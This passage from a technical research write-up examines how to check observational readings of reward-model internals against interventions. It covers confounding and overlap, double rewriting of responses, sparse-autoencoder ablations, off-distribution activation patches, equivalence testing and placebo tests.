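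Now suppose that every response with the feature is long, while the other group stays as it was. We can still estimate the feature's effect on long responses by comparing them with the 20 long responses that lack it. No short response has the feature, though, so overlap fails there, and a regression can give an estimate for short responses only by assuming that the effect is the same as for long ones. If every response without the feature is also short, we can't estimate the feature's effect at either length. The raw difference is then 2.5 points, and the data fit equally well whether the feature adds 2.5 points and length adds none, or length adds 2.5 and the feature adds none. A feature that just detects length would produce this pattern, and collecting more responses of the same kind wouldn't help.

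### Which covariates to balance

The prompt is the first confounder that should be controlled for. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt matter in training, so average rewards can differ between prompts for no meaningful reason. If a feature is active mostly on one kind of prompt, those differences affect its association with the reward unless the analyst compares responses to the same prompt.

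Besides the prompt, the useful covariates are attributes that exist before the model computes the feature and that influence the reward other than through the feature. Length, formatting and topic qualify, because the text is complete before the model reads it. An attribute that predicts the feature but doesn't influence the reward is better left out, since matching on it leaves fewer comparable responses without removing any bias.

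Adjusting for the complete text of a response leaves no comparison to make, because the model computes the feature from the text, and identical responses therefore have the same feature value. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off for text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a document. Adjusting for a weak embedding leaves confounding in place, but a rich embedding predicts the treatment perfectly, so treated and untreated texts no longer overlap.

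Their remedy is to remove the information about the treatment from the embedding before adjusting for the embedding. They designed it for experiments that assign generated texts to readers at random, and it doesn't work for the length example. Subtracting each group's average length removes everything that the feature predicts about length and leaves a covariate unrelated to the feature. A linear regression that adjusts for this covariate gives the raw difference of 1.7.

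Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, measured the trade-off on data where they had set the true effect to 2. They took real newsgroup posts and European Union laws, then generated an artificial treatment and outcome that both depended on a document's topic. The adjustment methods used the text but not the topic labels. One method matched documents on 128 features from a sparse autoencoder, and another matched only on a subset of those features that predicted the treatment. A third applied double machine learning to ordinary embeddings. "Kept" in the table is the share of treated documents for which matching found a counterpart.

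| Adjustment | Religion or not: error | Kept | Three topics: error | Kept | EU laws, five labels: error | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | | 0.157 | | 0.286 | |
| Matching, all features | 0.006 | 0.4% | 0.021 | 0.3% | 0.034 | 0.25% |
| Matching, selected features | 0.039 | 82% | 0.027 | 4.8% | 0.031 | 0.4% |
| Double machine learning, embeddings | 0.120 | | 0.191 | | 0.291 | |

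Matching on all the features removed most of the bias but discarded nearly all the data. With three topics, only 0.3 percent of the posts remained, or roughly 40. Matching on selected features kept most of the sample in the religion test but produced a larger error. It reduced the standardized imbalance in the topic from 0.55 to about 0.2, a figure Zhong and colleagues could calculate only because they knew the confounder.

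The embeddings did worse than no adjustment. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the simple models they used for treatment and outcome couldn't extract the topic from a dense vector. Their tests were also easier than the problem a reward model researcher faces, because treatment was assigned partly at random. Documents on the same topic could fall in either group, whereas the text fully determines a feature's activation.

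#### Later activations

Zhong and colleagues assume that every text existed before the treatment. Inside a network, the order of computation determines what comes before the treatment, so an analyst who wants a feature's total effect shouldn't adjust for activations that the feature can influence.

For example, suppose half of all responses activate a feature F, which detects a polite opening. Half of all responses are correct, independently of F. A later feature M is active if the response is polite, correct or both. The reward is 0.5 if M is active, plus 1 if the response is correct. F always activates M, which would otherwise be active in half of responses, so the total effect of F on the reward is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

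An analyst who adjusts for M compares polite and impolite responses in which M is active. The polite ones are correct half the time and average 1.0. The impolite ones must all be correct, or M would be inactive, so they average 1.5. The adjusted difference is therefore −0.5, whereas the total effect is 0.25, and the direct effect is zero because F reaches the reward only through M. Adjusting for M creates a link between politeness and incorrect answers that didn't exist before. A balance check would not detect this, since M is perfectly balanced within the comparison.

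Adjusting for correctness instead would give the right answer. F makes no difference among correct responses and adds 0.5 among incorrect ones, for an average of 0.25. Regressing the reward on sparse features from several layers has the same problem as with M, because each early feature's coefficient is then conditional on the later features.

Whether length is a confounder depends on which intervention the analyst has in mind. Adding a worked example to a response makes it longer, so some of the example's effect on the reward may come through length, and adjusting for length would remove that part. Switching off an internal feature that detects worked examples doesn't change the text's length, so length is a confounder when estimating the effect of that intervention, and the analyst should adjust for it.

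### Rewriting responses

An analyst can also write a comparable response instead of searching for one. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) did this in *RATE* to estimate how much attributes such as length, sentiment and helpfulness affect a reward model's score. Their *naive estimator* is the average reward of responses with the attribute minus the average reward of those without it, like the raw difference of 1.7 above. For the causal estimate, they asked GPT-4o to rewrite each response so that only the attribute changed.

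A language model rarely changes only one thing when it rewrites a response. It may also correct spelling, tidy formatting and substitute its own phrasing, and the reward model may respond to any of these changes. In one example, the attribute being tested is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should hardly affect the score. The original begins "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" and scores 0.064 with ArmoRM. The rewrite begins "Picture", has no typing errors, and scores 0.096. Comparing the two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 0.032.

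Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the response a second time to restore the original attribute. The second rewrite begins with "Imagine" again but keeps the corrected spelling, and it scores 0.095. Comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated drop in score of 0.001.

Write Re(y, w) for the rewrite of response y that sets the attribute to w, and suppose that y has the attribute. The two estimates are

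single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

double rewrite: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

The proof that the second is unbiased divides a response into the attribute W, properties Z that rewriting preserves (such as the language), and properties ξ that it may alter (such as spelling). It needs two assumptions. The reward must be a sum of one part that depends on W and Z and another that depends on ξ. Each rewrite must also draw a new ξ from the same distribution, whichever way it changes W. If the average contribution of rewritten spelling and style is m, then

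single rewrite = effect of W + R_ξ(original) − m

double rewrite = effect of W + m − m = effect of W

on average over rewrites. The errors don't disappear, but both sides of the comparison now contain them.

Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples for length, based on answers to questions from the ELI5 dataset, that illustrate the size of the correction. ArmoRM's scores for these examples give a naive estimate of 0.014 for the effect of being longer, a single-rewrite estimate of 0.019 and a double-rewrite estimate of 0.002. Eight responses are too few to establish the effect, but the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates also differed substantially in the full ELI5 sample.

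The naive and rewritten estimates also differed for real reward models. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the naive estimate overstated the preference for length. Other developers had built a successor to correct several of its suspected biases, including length. According to the double rewrites, the successor no longer favored length but had begun to penalize complexity. Fein and colleagues found that length bias persisted in the strong reward models they tested, so it isn't merely an artifact of naive estimates.

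In another test, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, so length should have had almost no effect on the reward. They sampled film reviews in eleven mixes. In one mix, 80 percent of positive reviews and 20 percent of negative ones were long, the same split as in the invented example. The naive estimate for length in that mix should equal 0.6 times the gap in reward between positive and negative reviews. The naive estimate did grow as the correlation between length and sentiment rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

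In the most extreme mix, every positive review was long and every negative one short, so there was no overlap and matching on sentiment would have been impossible. Rewriting still worked because it created the missing short positive and long negative reviews. In the other ten mixes, matching on sentiment would probably have worked too. Reber and colleagues compared rewriting only with the unadjusted difference, so their test doesn't show how much it improves on a sensible adjustment.

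#### Where a second rewrite fails

The second rewrite can't restore information that the first one removed. One helpful response summarizes a conversation about treatment options for anxiety and scores 0.164. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking", which scores 0.047. Asked to make that more helpful, it wrote a request for more details, which scores 0.040. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives helpfulness an effect of 0.117, while comparing the two rewrites gives −0.007. The first estimate is surely closer to the truth in this case, because the lost content was what made the response helpful. Reber and colleagues didn't show the rewriter the prompt, and they note that this could be a problem for complex attributes such as helpfulness. Double rewriting is more convincing for length or sentiment, though a large cut in length can also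 lose information.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses and propose behaviors that might explain the difference in score. They then tested each proposal by rewriting the responses, adding the behavior to the low-scoring one and removing it from the high-scoring one. Across three reward models, adding the behavior raised the score for 46 to 50 percent of proposals, and removing it lowered the score for 44 to 47 percent. Only 35 to 38 percent passed both tests.

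Requiring a proposal to pass both tests is strict. Suppose the behavior is worth τ points and the act of rewriting changes any response's reward by δ. Adding the behavior changes the reward by τ + δ and removing it changes the reward by −τ + δ, so a proposal passes both tests only if τ is larger than |δ|. Some of the failures may therefore be real but small effects. Even so, most of the differences that looked like explanations didn't pass both tests. Training the explaining model on the results of earlier tests raised the share that passed both to between 38 and 48 percent.

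### Sparse features in a preference model

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, combined changes to the text with changes inside the network. They studied a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) and trained sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features on each of six layers. They used a four-step gradient estimate to shortlist 300 features, then ablated them one at a time.

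One feature was active on the phrase "I don't know". In one pair, removing it raised the reward of the preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02 but didn't change the other response's reward, because the feature wasn't active there. To test the interpretation, Riggs and Brinkmann wrote several replies to a question about the capital of France. Ablating the feature raised the reward of every reply in which it was active, but it didn't close the gap with the better replies, partly because the replies also differed in punctuation and the model gave higher rewards to those with it.

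The same thing happened with other features. The model gave low scores to web addresses, and ablating the five most important features for web addresses didn't close the gap between their scores and that of an unrelated fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. Ablating four related features reduced this gain but returned the score to that of the plain answer in only two versions of the text.

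If the texts differ in several ways, an ablation should remove only part of the raw difference between them. In the length example, ablating the feature would remove 0.5 of the raw difference of 1.7, and the remaining 1.2 would not be evidence against the ablation. Some of the difference may also remain because several features represent the same property, or because the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct the activations perfectly. For web addresses, many of the relevant features pointed in similar directions, which suggests that ablating five of them left others in place.

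Internal features can help an analyst notice an accidental change to the text. In a discussion of the study, Riggs gave the example of shortening a response to test for length bias and accidentally removing its final punctuation. If the features active before and after the edit include one for punctuation, the analyst knows that the edit changed more than length.

These features matter less on ordinary text than in the examples, because Riggs and Brinkmann used the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, out of about 155,000, and examined each feature on the responses that its removal affected most. In the training data, a reader found "I don't know" only in the preferred response in 165 pairs and only in the dispreferred one in 230. A model trained on these pairs using the Bradley-Terry loss, with the phrase's presence as its only input, would learn a penalty of ln(230/165), or 0.33 points,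 compared with 1.23 points in the example above. For web addresses, the counts were 199 and 940, which would give a penalty of 1.55 points.

These counts also help distinguish whether a reward model responds to a feature from whether it should, two questions that are easily confused when the feature is called "spurious". Web addresses may be common in bad responses for reasons unrelated to the addresses themselves, such as a language model's tendency to invent them. The association between addresses and quality would then be confounded. But a reward model that learns to penalize addresses still lowers the score because of them, and an ablation or a rewrite will correctly detect that effect. Adjusting for response quality therefore helps show what the model responds to, but it can't show whether the model should respond to it.

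### What balance on measured attributes leaves out

A balanced covariate can still confound the comparison if its categories are coarse. Suppose the reward rises by 0.01 points per word instead of jumping by 2 for long responses. If long responses with the feature average 400 words and those without it average 350, matching on "long" leaves a false difference of 0.5 points, as large as the feature's own effect.

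The rule of thumb for balance also does not account for how strongly a covariate affects the reward. Suppose about half of the responses in each group are correct, and correctness raises the reward by 6 points. A standardized imbalance of 0.1 then means that the groups' shares of correct responses differ by about 5 percentage points, which adds 0.3 points to the estimate. The same imbalance in an attribute that raises the reward by 0.2 points would add only 0.01.

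Unmeasured attributes are harder to deal with. If matching leaves a difference of 0.5 points, a hidden attribute present in 30 percent of responses with the feature and 20 percent of the others could explain all of it if the attribute raised the score by 5 points. That effect would be large but not absurd for a model like Skywork, whose scores for the two responses in a helpfulness pair differed by 6.4 points on average.

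Reward model scores also depend on details that few analysts would think to record. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues) found that minor transformations of the input substantially reduced the accuracy of leading reward models, sometimes to well below chance. Two sets of responses could match on length, topic, sentiment and correctness and still differ in wording that changes the score. Because the feature also depends on wording, there is no reason to expect these differences to average out.

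Balancing text attributes also cannot separate two internal features that are active on the same responses. If one affects the reward and the other only occurs alongside it, both will have the same association with the reward, however closely the responses are matched. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida use correlations only to choose where to intervene. They find neurons whose activations correlate strongly with known bias attributes, then suppress those neurons while the model scores a response. This search would also select a neuron that tracks length without affecting the reward, but suppressing that neuron would not change the length bias.

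## Whether the intervention is a fair benchmark

When a reading disagrees with a patch, the patch may be misleading. A patch gives the true effect of the change the experimenter made, but that change can put the network in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. In that case, the result is weak evidence about how the model normally scores responses. Patching effects also vary with the replacement activation and the prompts, so a reading can agree with one patch but not another.

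### Activations the model never produces

Swapping in an activation from another response can create an unrealistic combination of activations, even though the model did produce the swapped-in value. Suppose activations x and y each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If one response gives (1.5, 1.5) and another gives (−1.5, −1.5), copying y from the second into the first gives (1.5, −1.5), a pair that almost never occurs although each value is ordinary on its own.

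In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that this problem is general. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, swapping one coordinate between two of them can produce a point as far as r√2 from the center. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains the result of every swap. They also tested three common interventions on language models, and in each case the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than a second natural sample was.

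Some of these departures are harmless because moving the activation in that direction does not affect later layers. Others switch on a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In a small hand-built network, Grant and colleagues added the average difference between classes A and B to two examples of class B. The network then classified both as A, as intended, but one example's score came entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input.

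Another example from Grant and colleagues closely resembles a reward head. The score is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and on natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so they cancel. With all four values at 1, the score is 1. Replacing h₂ with 3, its value on another input, lowers the score to −1. Direct attribution predicts this change exactly, so the reading and the patch agree. But both make h₂ look important, although natural variation in h₁ and h₂ never changes the score. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in real models, but partial compensation between components is a milder version of it.

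A patch can also leave the output on the tested prompt unchanged but change it on other prompts. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant* change and note that nobody could test every context where one might appear.

These risks are smallest near the reward head. After the last MLP, only normalization and a linear head remain, so a patch there can't activate a hidden pathway. A patch in the first layer passes through the whole network, which is another reason for caution about the very large first-layer effects in Skywork.

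### Flagging unnatural patches

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual an activation is, given how activations normally vary together:

D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

Here a is the activation, μ is the average natural activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. In the example with x and y, the natural point (1.5, 1.5) and the patched point (1.5, −1.5) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.5 and 6.7, because only the patched point goes against the correlation between x and y.

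Nadaf's library checks whether patched activations are unusual. It estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of each component's activations from ordinary responses, and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance D from the mean exceeds 2. A flagged patch counts as "pernicious" if it changes the reward by at least 10 percent of the original gap between the responses, and as "harmless" otherwise. Nadaf reports no results from the check, and the threshold is far too low. For normally distributed activations with d values, D² averages d, so an ordinary activation with 4,096 values has a distance of about 64. The check would flag nearly everything, and "pernicious" would just mean "has a large effect". A better threshold would come from held-out natural activations, such as the distance that only 1 percent of them exceed.

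Even with a better threshold, the check would miss many unnatural patches. It tests each component's output separately, and a swapped-in activation will usually pass because it is a natural output of that component. To detect an unnatural combination of outputs, the analyst has to measure the residual stream after the patch.

The distance also assumes that natural activations form a single cluster. If a component writes values near +1 on some responses and near −1 on others, the average value of 0 may never occur, yet its distance is zero. *MahaVar* (2026) describes detectors of unfamiliar inputs that avoid this problem by fitting a separate distribution to each class. A reward model has no ready-made classes, so the analyst would have to choose groups, such as refusals and answers containing code.

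How far an intervention moves the activations doesn't measure how harmful it is, because a large move in a direction the model ignores changes nothing, while a small move can activate a hidden pathway. The size of the effect isn't a reliable measure of harm either, because genuine mechanisms also have large effects and dormant changes have no effect on the tested prompt.

A more direct test moves the patched activation to the nearest point among natural activations and runs the model again. In the hand-built network, this removes the effect that came through the silent unit. But it also removes the effect on the other example, which came through a unit that natural inputs use, so the test can reject effects it should accept.

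Nadaf cites Grant and colleagues for the claim that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects are spurious. But Grant and colleagues constructed their harmful cases as examples, which show that the problem can occur but not how often. Dismissing a patching result therefore requires evidence about that particular patch.

### Zeros, averages and swapped activations

Suppose a component adds 5.5 points to the score of the preferred response, 4.5 to the dispreferred one and 5 to the average response. No later component depends on its output, and normalization has no effect.

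| Replacement for the activation | Drop in the preferred response's reward | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 5.5 | Everything the component adds |
| Its average over many responses | 0.5 | How this response differs from the average one |
| Its value on the dispreferred response | 1.0 | How the two responses differ |

All three results are correct, but only the last concerns the preference between the two responses. Each reading must also be compared with the intervention whose effect it predicts. The direct attribution on the preferred response, 5.5, predicts the effect of zeroing, while the difference between the two responses' attributions, 1.0, predicts the effect of the swap.

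The choice of replacement values can also change conclusions about real networks. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reexamined a published circuit for the "Mary and John" task by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behavior remained. The circuit scored lower when the replacements came from other prompts than when they were averages. When averages were used, the score rose as more prompts were averaged.

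In other cases the choice of ablation method makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how a model picks up off-by-one addition, in which every sum is one too high. Ablating a set of attention heads reduced accuracy on this task to 0 percent and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100 percent, whether the ablation used zeros, averages or activations specific to each example.

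Removing part of a model's computation and patching it can seem to give contradictory results. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written steps. Removing these vectors from one model raised its arithmetic accuracy from 30.8 to 39.1 percent. Yet copying them from a clean run into a corrupted one restored the clean output better than copying activations from any other position. The vectors strongly influenced the answer but didn't improve it on average.

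A large effect also doesn't show that a component is specific to the behavior under study. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, depending on the method used to find the circuits. For circuits of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. The main findings held whether ablation replaced activations with zeros or with averages.

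An early MLP in a reward model may be necessary for processing any text. Ablating it would then change the reward greatly, but observational evidence that the MLP contributes little to a preference for helpfulness in particular could still be correct. Repeating the ablation on unrelated preference pairs would help distinguish a general role in processing text from a specific role in that preference.

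### Variation across prompts and settings

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact patching effects for the connections in GPT-2 small on many inputs. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. Each patch is exact for its own input, so this variation comes from differences between inputs rather than measurement error, and a single input is a poor guide to the average. If effects in a reward model vary as much, the standard error of an average over n pairs is about 0.5/√n times the mean, and reducing it to 10 percent of the mean takes about 25 pairs.

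Gradient estimates varied more relative to their means than the exact effects did, and their standard deviations often exceeded their means. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to noise in the approximation. However, the estimates generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects. Their relative variation was higher because their means were smaller by an even greater proportion, so part of the problem is that the gradient underestimates the average effect.

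Whole circuits were less stable. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts and repeated the search, two circuits shared on average 56 percent of the connections found in either one. They tentatively suggest 80 percent as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. In one language model, changing both the replacement activation and the way of combining scores across prompts reduced the overlap to 9 percent. The search estimated scores from gradients and then applied a cutoff, so a tiny change in score can add or remove a connection. The figures therefore don't show that patching itself is this unstable.

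More data can't always single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behavior perfectly, and several incompatible algorithms passed every intervention test. These results don't make the effect of any particular patch ambiguous, but they limit what we can infer from that effect. Joshi and colleagues note that ablating a circuit establishes the effect of that ablation on the tested prompts, not that the behavior has a unique location. It is therefore safer to judge a reading by whether it predicts effects than by whether it recovers a unique mechanism.

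Economists' benchmarks are uncertain too. The 95 percent interval around LaLonde's benchmark for men runs from about −$47 to $1,819, so a nonexperimental estimate of $1,500 would not be clearly wrong. The benchmark also shifted whenever later researchers changed the sample.

Reward model researchers can compute the reading and the patching effect on the same pairs, so they should subtract one from the other on each pair and average the differences to estimate the reading's average error. Suppose patching effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across pairs, but the reading's error has a standard deviation of only 0.1. With 25 pairs, the standard error of the average error is 0.02 points. It would be about 0.14 points if the readings and patches came from separate sets of 25 pairs and the readings varied about as much as the patching effects.

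### What counts as agreement

An observational reading can match the result of a patch by one standard but not by another. The table gives made-up effects, in reward points, for four components.

| Component | Patch | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.0 | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| Q | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| S | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

Reading 1 has every sign right and a perfect rank correlation, but it is off by as much as 4 points. Reading 2 is never off by more than 0.4 points, but it has two wrong signs and puts R and S in the wrong order. Both identify the top two components.

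The right standard depends on the decision. Identifying the top components is enough to make a shortlist for patching. Deciding whether a feature raises or lowers the score requires the correct sign, though a wrong sign on a negligible effect does little harm. Predicting how an edit will change the rewards requires an error within a stated tolerance.

In *How Close Is Close Enough?*, Wilde and Hollister (2007) compared propensity-score matching with a class-size experiment in Tennessee. They mainly asked whether the nonexperimental estimate would have led to the wrong decision about the program, and by that standard matching performed poorly.

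For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the tolerance can be based on the preference probability. The logistic function σ, which converts the reward gap between two responses into that probability, has a maximum slope of ¼, so an error of 0.2 points in the gap changes the probability by at most 5 percentage points. A tolerance of 0.2 points would be useless for ArmoRM, because Nadaf found average gaps of only 0.02 to 0.10 points, depending on the quality tested.

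#### No significant difference is not equivalence

A common shortcut is to test whether the reading and the patch differ significantly and to report agreement if they don't. As in the drug-trial comparisons, this test is easy to pass when estimates are imprecise.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The analyst sets a tolerance in advance and claims agreement only if the data rule out a larger average error. At the usual 5 percent level, the 90 percent confidence interval for the average error must lie entirely within the tolerance. Steiner and Wong recommend running both tests together, which gives four possible results. The table uses a tolerance of 0.5 points.

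| Average error | Standard error | Significantly different from zero? | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | No | −0.06 to 0.26 | Equivalent |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.22 to 0.38 | Different, but trivially |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.71 to 1.69 | Different |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | No | −0.42 to 1.22 | Undetermined |

Under the common shortcut, the last row would count as agreement even though the average error could be more than twice the tolerance. The shortcut would also count the second row as a failure, where the reading is accurate enough.

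Showing equivalence takes more data than failing to find a difference. If a reading's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 point, an analyst needs about 35 pairs for an 80 percent chance of passing this test. At Nadaf's speed, patching one component on 35 pairs would take about 16 minutes.

#### Agreement on interventions that training supports

An average error of zero can hide large errors on individual responses. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a stricter definition, which applies the tolerance to each intervention. An attribution is *faithful* for a given model, set of interventions and tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement, which for a reward model would mean

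|Δr − Δr̂| ≤ ξ

where Δr is the change in reward when someone runs the intervention and Δr̂ is the change that the attribution predicts without running it. The second is validity, which requires that training exposed the model to the altered states or explicitly prepared it for them.

Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet these conditions. It is trained to fill in masked words, so an input with a word masked at test time resembles its training inputs. Its predictions are a sum of contributions from labeled concepts and a remainder, so the effect of editing a concept can be predicted exactly. A concept edit is valid when the edited value stays within the range observed in the model.

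By this definition, most of the interventions in earlier sections are not valid benchmarks. Ordinary reward models are never trained with zeroed MLPs or with activations combined from two different responses. Rewritten responses come much closer to meeting the definition, since they are ordinary text. Intervening on SARM's features also comes close to meeting it, because most of them are already zero on any given input.

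The validity condition is probably stricter than necessary for edits followed only by a linear head, because their results are predictable whether or not the model encountered such states in training. The condition does matter for edits in earlier layers, where agreement might show only that the reading predicts how the model behaves in a state it never normally enters.

Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The attribution could predict the effect of every edit to that concept, but the label would mislead anyone who relied on it.

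## Which checks justify using a reading in place of an intervention

An analyst who accepts patching as a fair benchmark may still have too many components and responses to patch them all. Most of the checks that predicted agreement in economics have some equivalent inside a reward model, but researchers have tested only a few of them, mostly in ordinary language models. The best way to justify a reading is to run the intervention on a small random sample of cases and measure the reading's error directly, which economists can rarely do.

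### Matching the estimand

Studies that imitated drug trials agreed best with the trials whose treatments and outcomes they copied most closely. In a reward model, the reading should likewise describe the same change that the intervention makes, to the same component and at the same token positions, with later components equally able to respond. Checking this takes no computation. Nadaf's comparison would have failed the check because neither the token positions nor the response of later components matched.

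The analyst can change either the reading or the intervention so that both measure the same effect. A fair test of direct attribution requires patching only the final token and holding every later component at its original output, so that only normalization can make the two results differ. That difference can still be large, since Baroni and colleagues found an average error of 49 percent in GPT-2 small. To match a total effect, the analyst needs a gradient estimate computed at the positions the patch will change.

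Checking that the attributions add up to the reward does not justify using them in place of an intervention. Nadaf's library runs this check, which catches some coding errors, but the attributions would still pass if the values of two components were accidentally swapped.

### Close pairs of responses

Education researchers usually got less bias when they drew comparison students from the same district, which reduces hidden differences between people. The nearest equivalent for a reward model is a pair of responses that differ in one narrow property, but it helps for a different reason. The change in activation between the two responses is smaller, so the gradient's straight-line estimate is less likely to be far off. Zhang and Wang's results support this in a language model, where the errors for attention heads more than doubled when the replacement came from another prompt instead of a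 one-token edit. No one appears to have tested it with preference pairs.

Direct attribution is no more reliable for small changes than for large ones, because a later component that cancels 70 percent of what an earlier one adds will do so in both cases.

A pair can also be too close, since rounding in bfloat16 may hide a patch's true effect of 0.02. Results from close pairs also apply only to close pairs. For example, swapping "perhaps" for "certainly" can show how a component responds to confident wording, but not why the model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one.

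### Errors on earlier prompts

In education, a pretest was the best single predictor of low bias. An analyst studying a network can go further and measure the reading's actual error on earlier prompts by patching them, which economists can't do for a student or a trainee.

Zhang and colleagues found that such errors often recur. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the error on new prompts, and their errors had also been large on earlier prompts. Adding each head's past error to its new estimate greatly improved the estimates on factual prompts but made them worse on names in Qwen2.5-7B.

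They also used past errors to choose which heads to patch on each new prompt, and compared this with patching the heads with the largest estimates, using the same total compute. With 16 patches per prompt, choosing by past errors reduced the error by 12 percent on names in Qwen3-8B, but increased it by 20 percent on facts in the same model and by 29 percent on names in Qwen2.5-7B. On facts, the heads with the largest estimates already tended to have the largest errors, so past errors could add little information.

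According to Zhang and colleagues, past errors can safely be used to correct estimates only if the analyst has patched each component on enough prompts, chosen without regard to the estimates. For a reward model, that means patching each component on randomly chosen preference pairs. It is unknown whether errors recur from one preference pair to the next. They may recur less than in these tests, where all the prompts for a task had a similar form.

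### Staying near ordinary activations

A lack of overlap makes an economist's estimate less reliable. A reward model always returns a score after a patch, so the problem affects the benchmark instead, because the patch may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces.

Nadaf's library checks for unusual activations and reports the share of components without a "pernicious" patch, warning the user when that share falls below 0.7. The library's threshold for labeling a patch pernicious is low, so the share mostly reflects how many components have large effects. Even a better threshold would not show that readings agree more closely with patches that stay near ordinary activations, and no published result shows this. An analyst could test it by grouping patches by how unusual the resulting residual stream is and comparing the reading's errors across groups.

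Discarding the unusual patches would change the quantity being estimated, as trimming did in the job-training data. The remaining patches would tend to involve components whose activations differ little between the two responses, and these may not include the components that drive the preference.

### Placebo tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Likewise, if an analyst tests 32,000 sparse features for a correlation with the reward at the 5 percent level, about 1,600 will pass even if none is related to it.

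The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss because even a random network passes along information about which words it received. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a randomized network rather than with chance.

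*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, shows why it matters to compare a probe's score on a trained model with its score on an untrained one. Probes scored 94 percent on the residual stream of a trained language model and 84 percent on that of a randomly initialized copy. If guessing would score 50 percent, probes could gain 34 of the 44 points above chance without any training of the language model.

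Sparse autoencoders have done poorly on such tests. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoders often got similar interpretability scores on trained and random models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder, such as its feature directions. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behavior, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. So even a successful intervention doesn't show that training found meaningful features. These results cast doubt on a feature's label, but not on its calculated contribution to the reward, f_i (w·d_i), which is correct arithmetic for any set of directions.

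#### Placebos for a reward model

None of these studies tested a reward model. The tests below follow from how reward models compute their scores, and no one appears to have published results from them.

For a concept direction, the simplest placebo is a random direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between w and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The six concepts that Nadaf measured in Skywork had cosines of 0.245 to 0.340, which are 16 to 22 standard deviations from zero. But this test is too easy to pass, because differences between real activations don't point in random directions. A harder test randomly swaps which text in each pair is labeled as showing the concept, then recomputes the direction. If these shuffled directions often had absolute cosines as large as 0.25, the original six cosines would be weak evidence.

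For direct attribution, the analyst can replace w with a random vector of the same norm. The typical size of w·c is then proportional to the norm of c, the component's output. If the last three MLPs still ranked highest, their rank would reflect the size of their outputs rather than their alignment with the reward head's direction. This test needs no new runs of the model.

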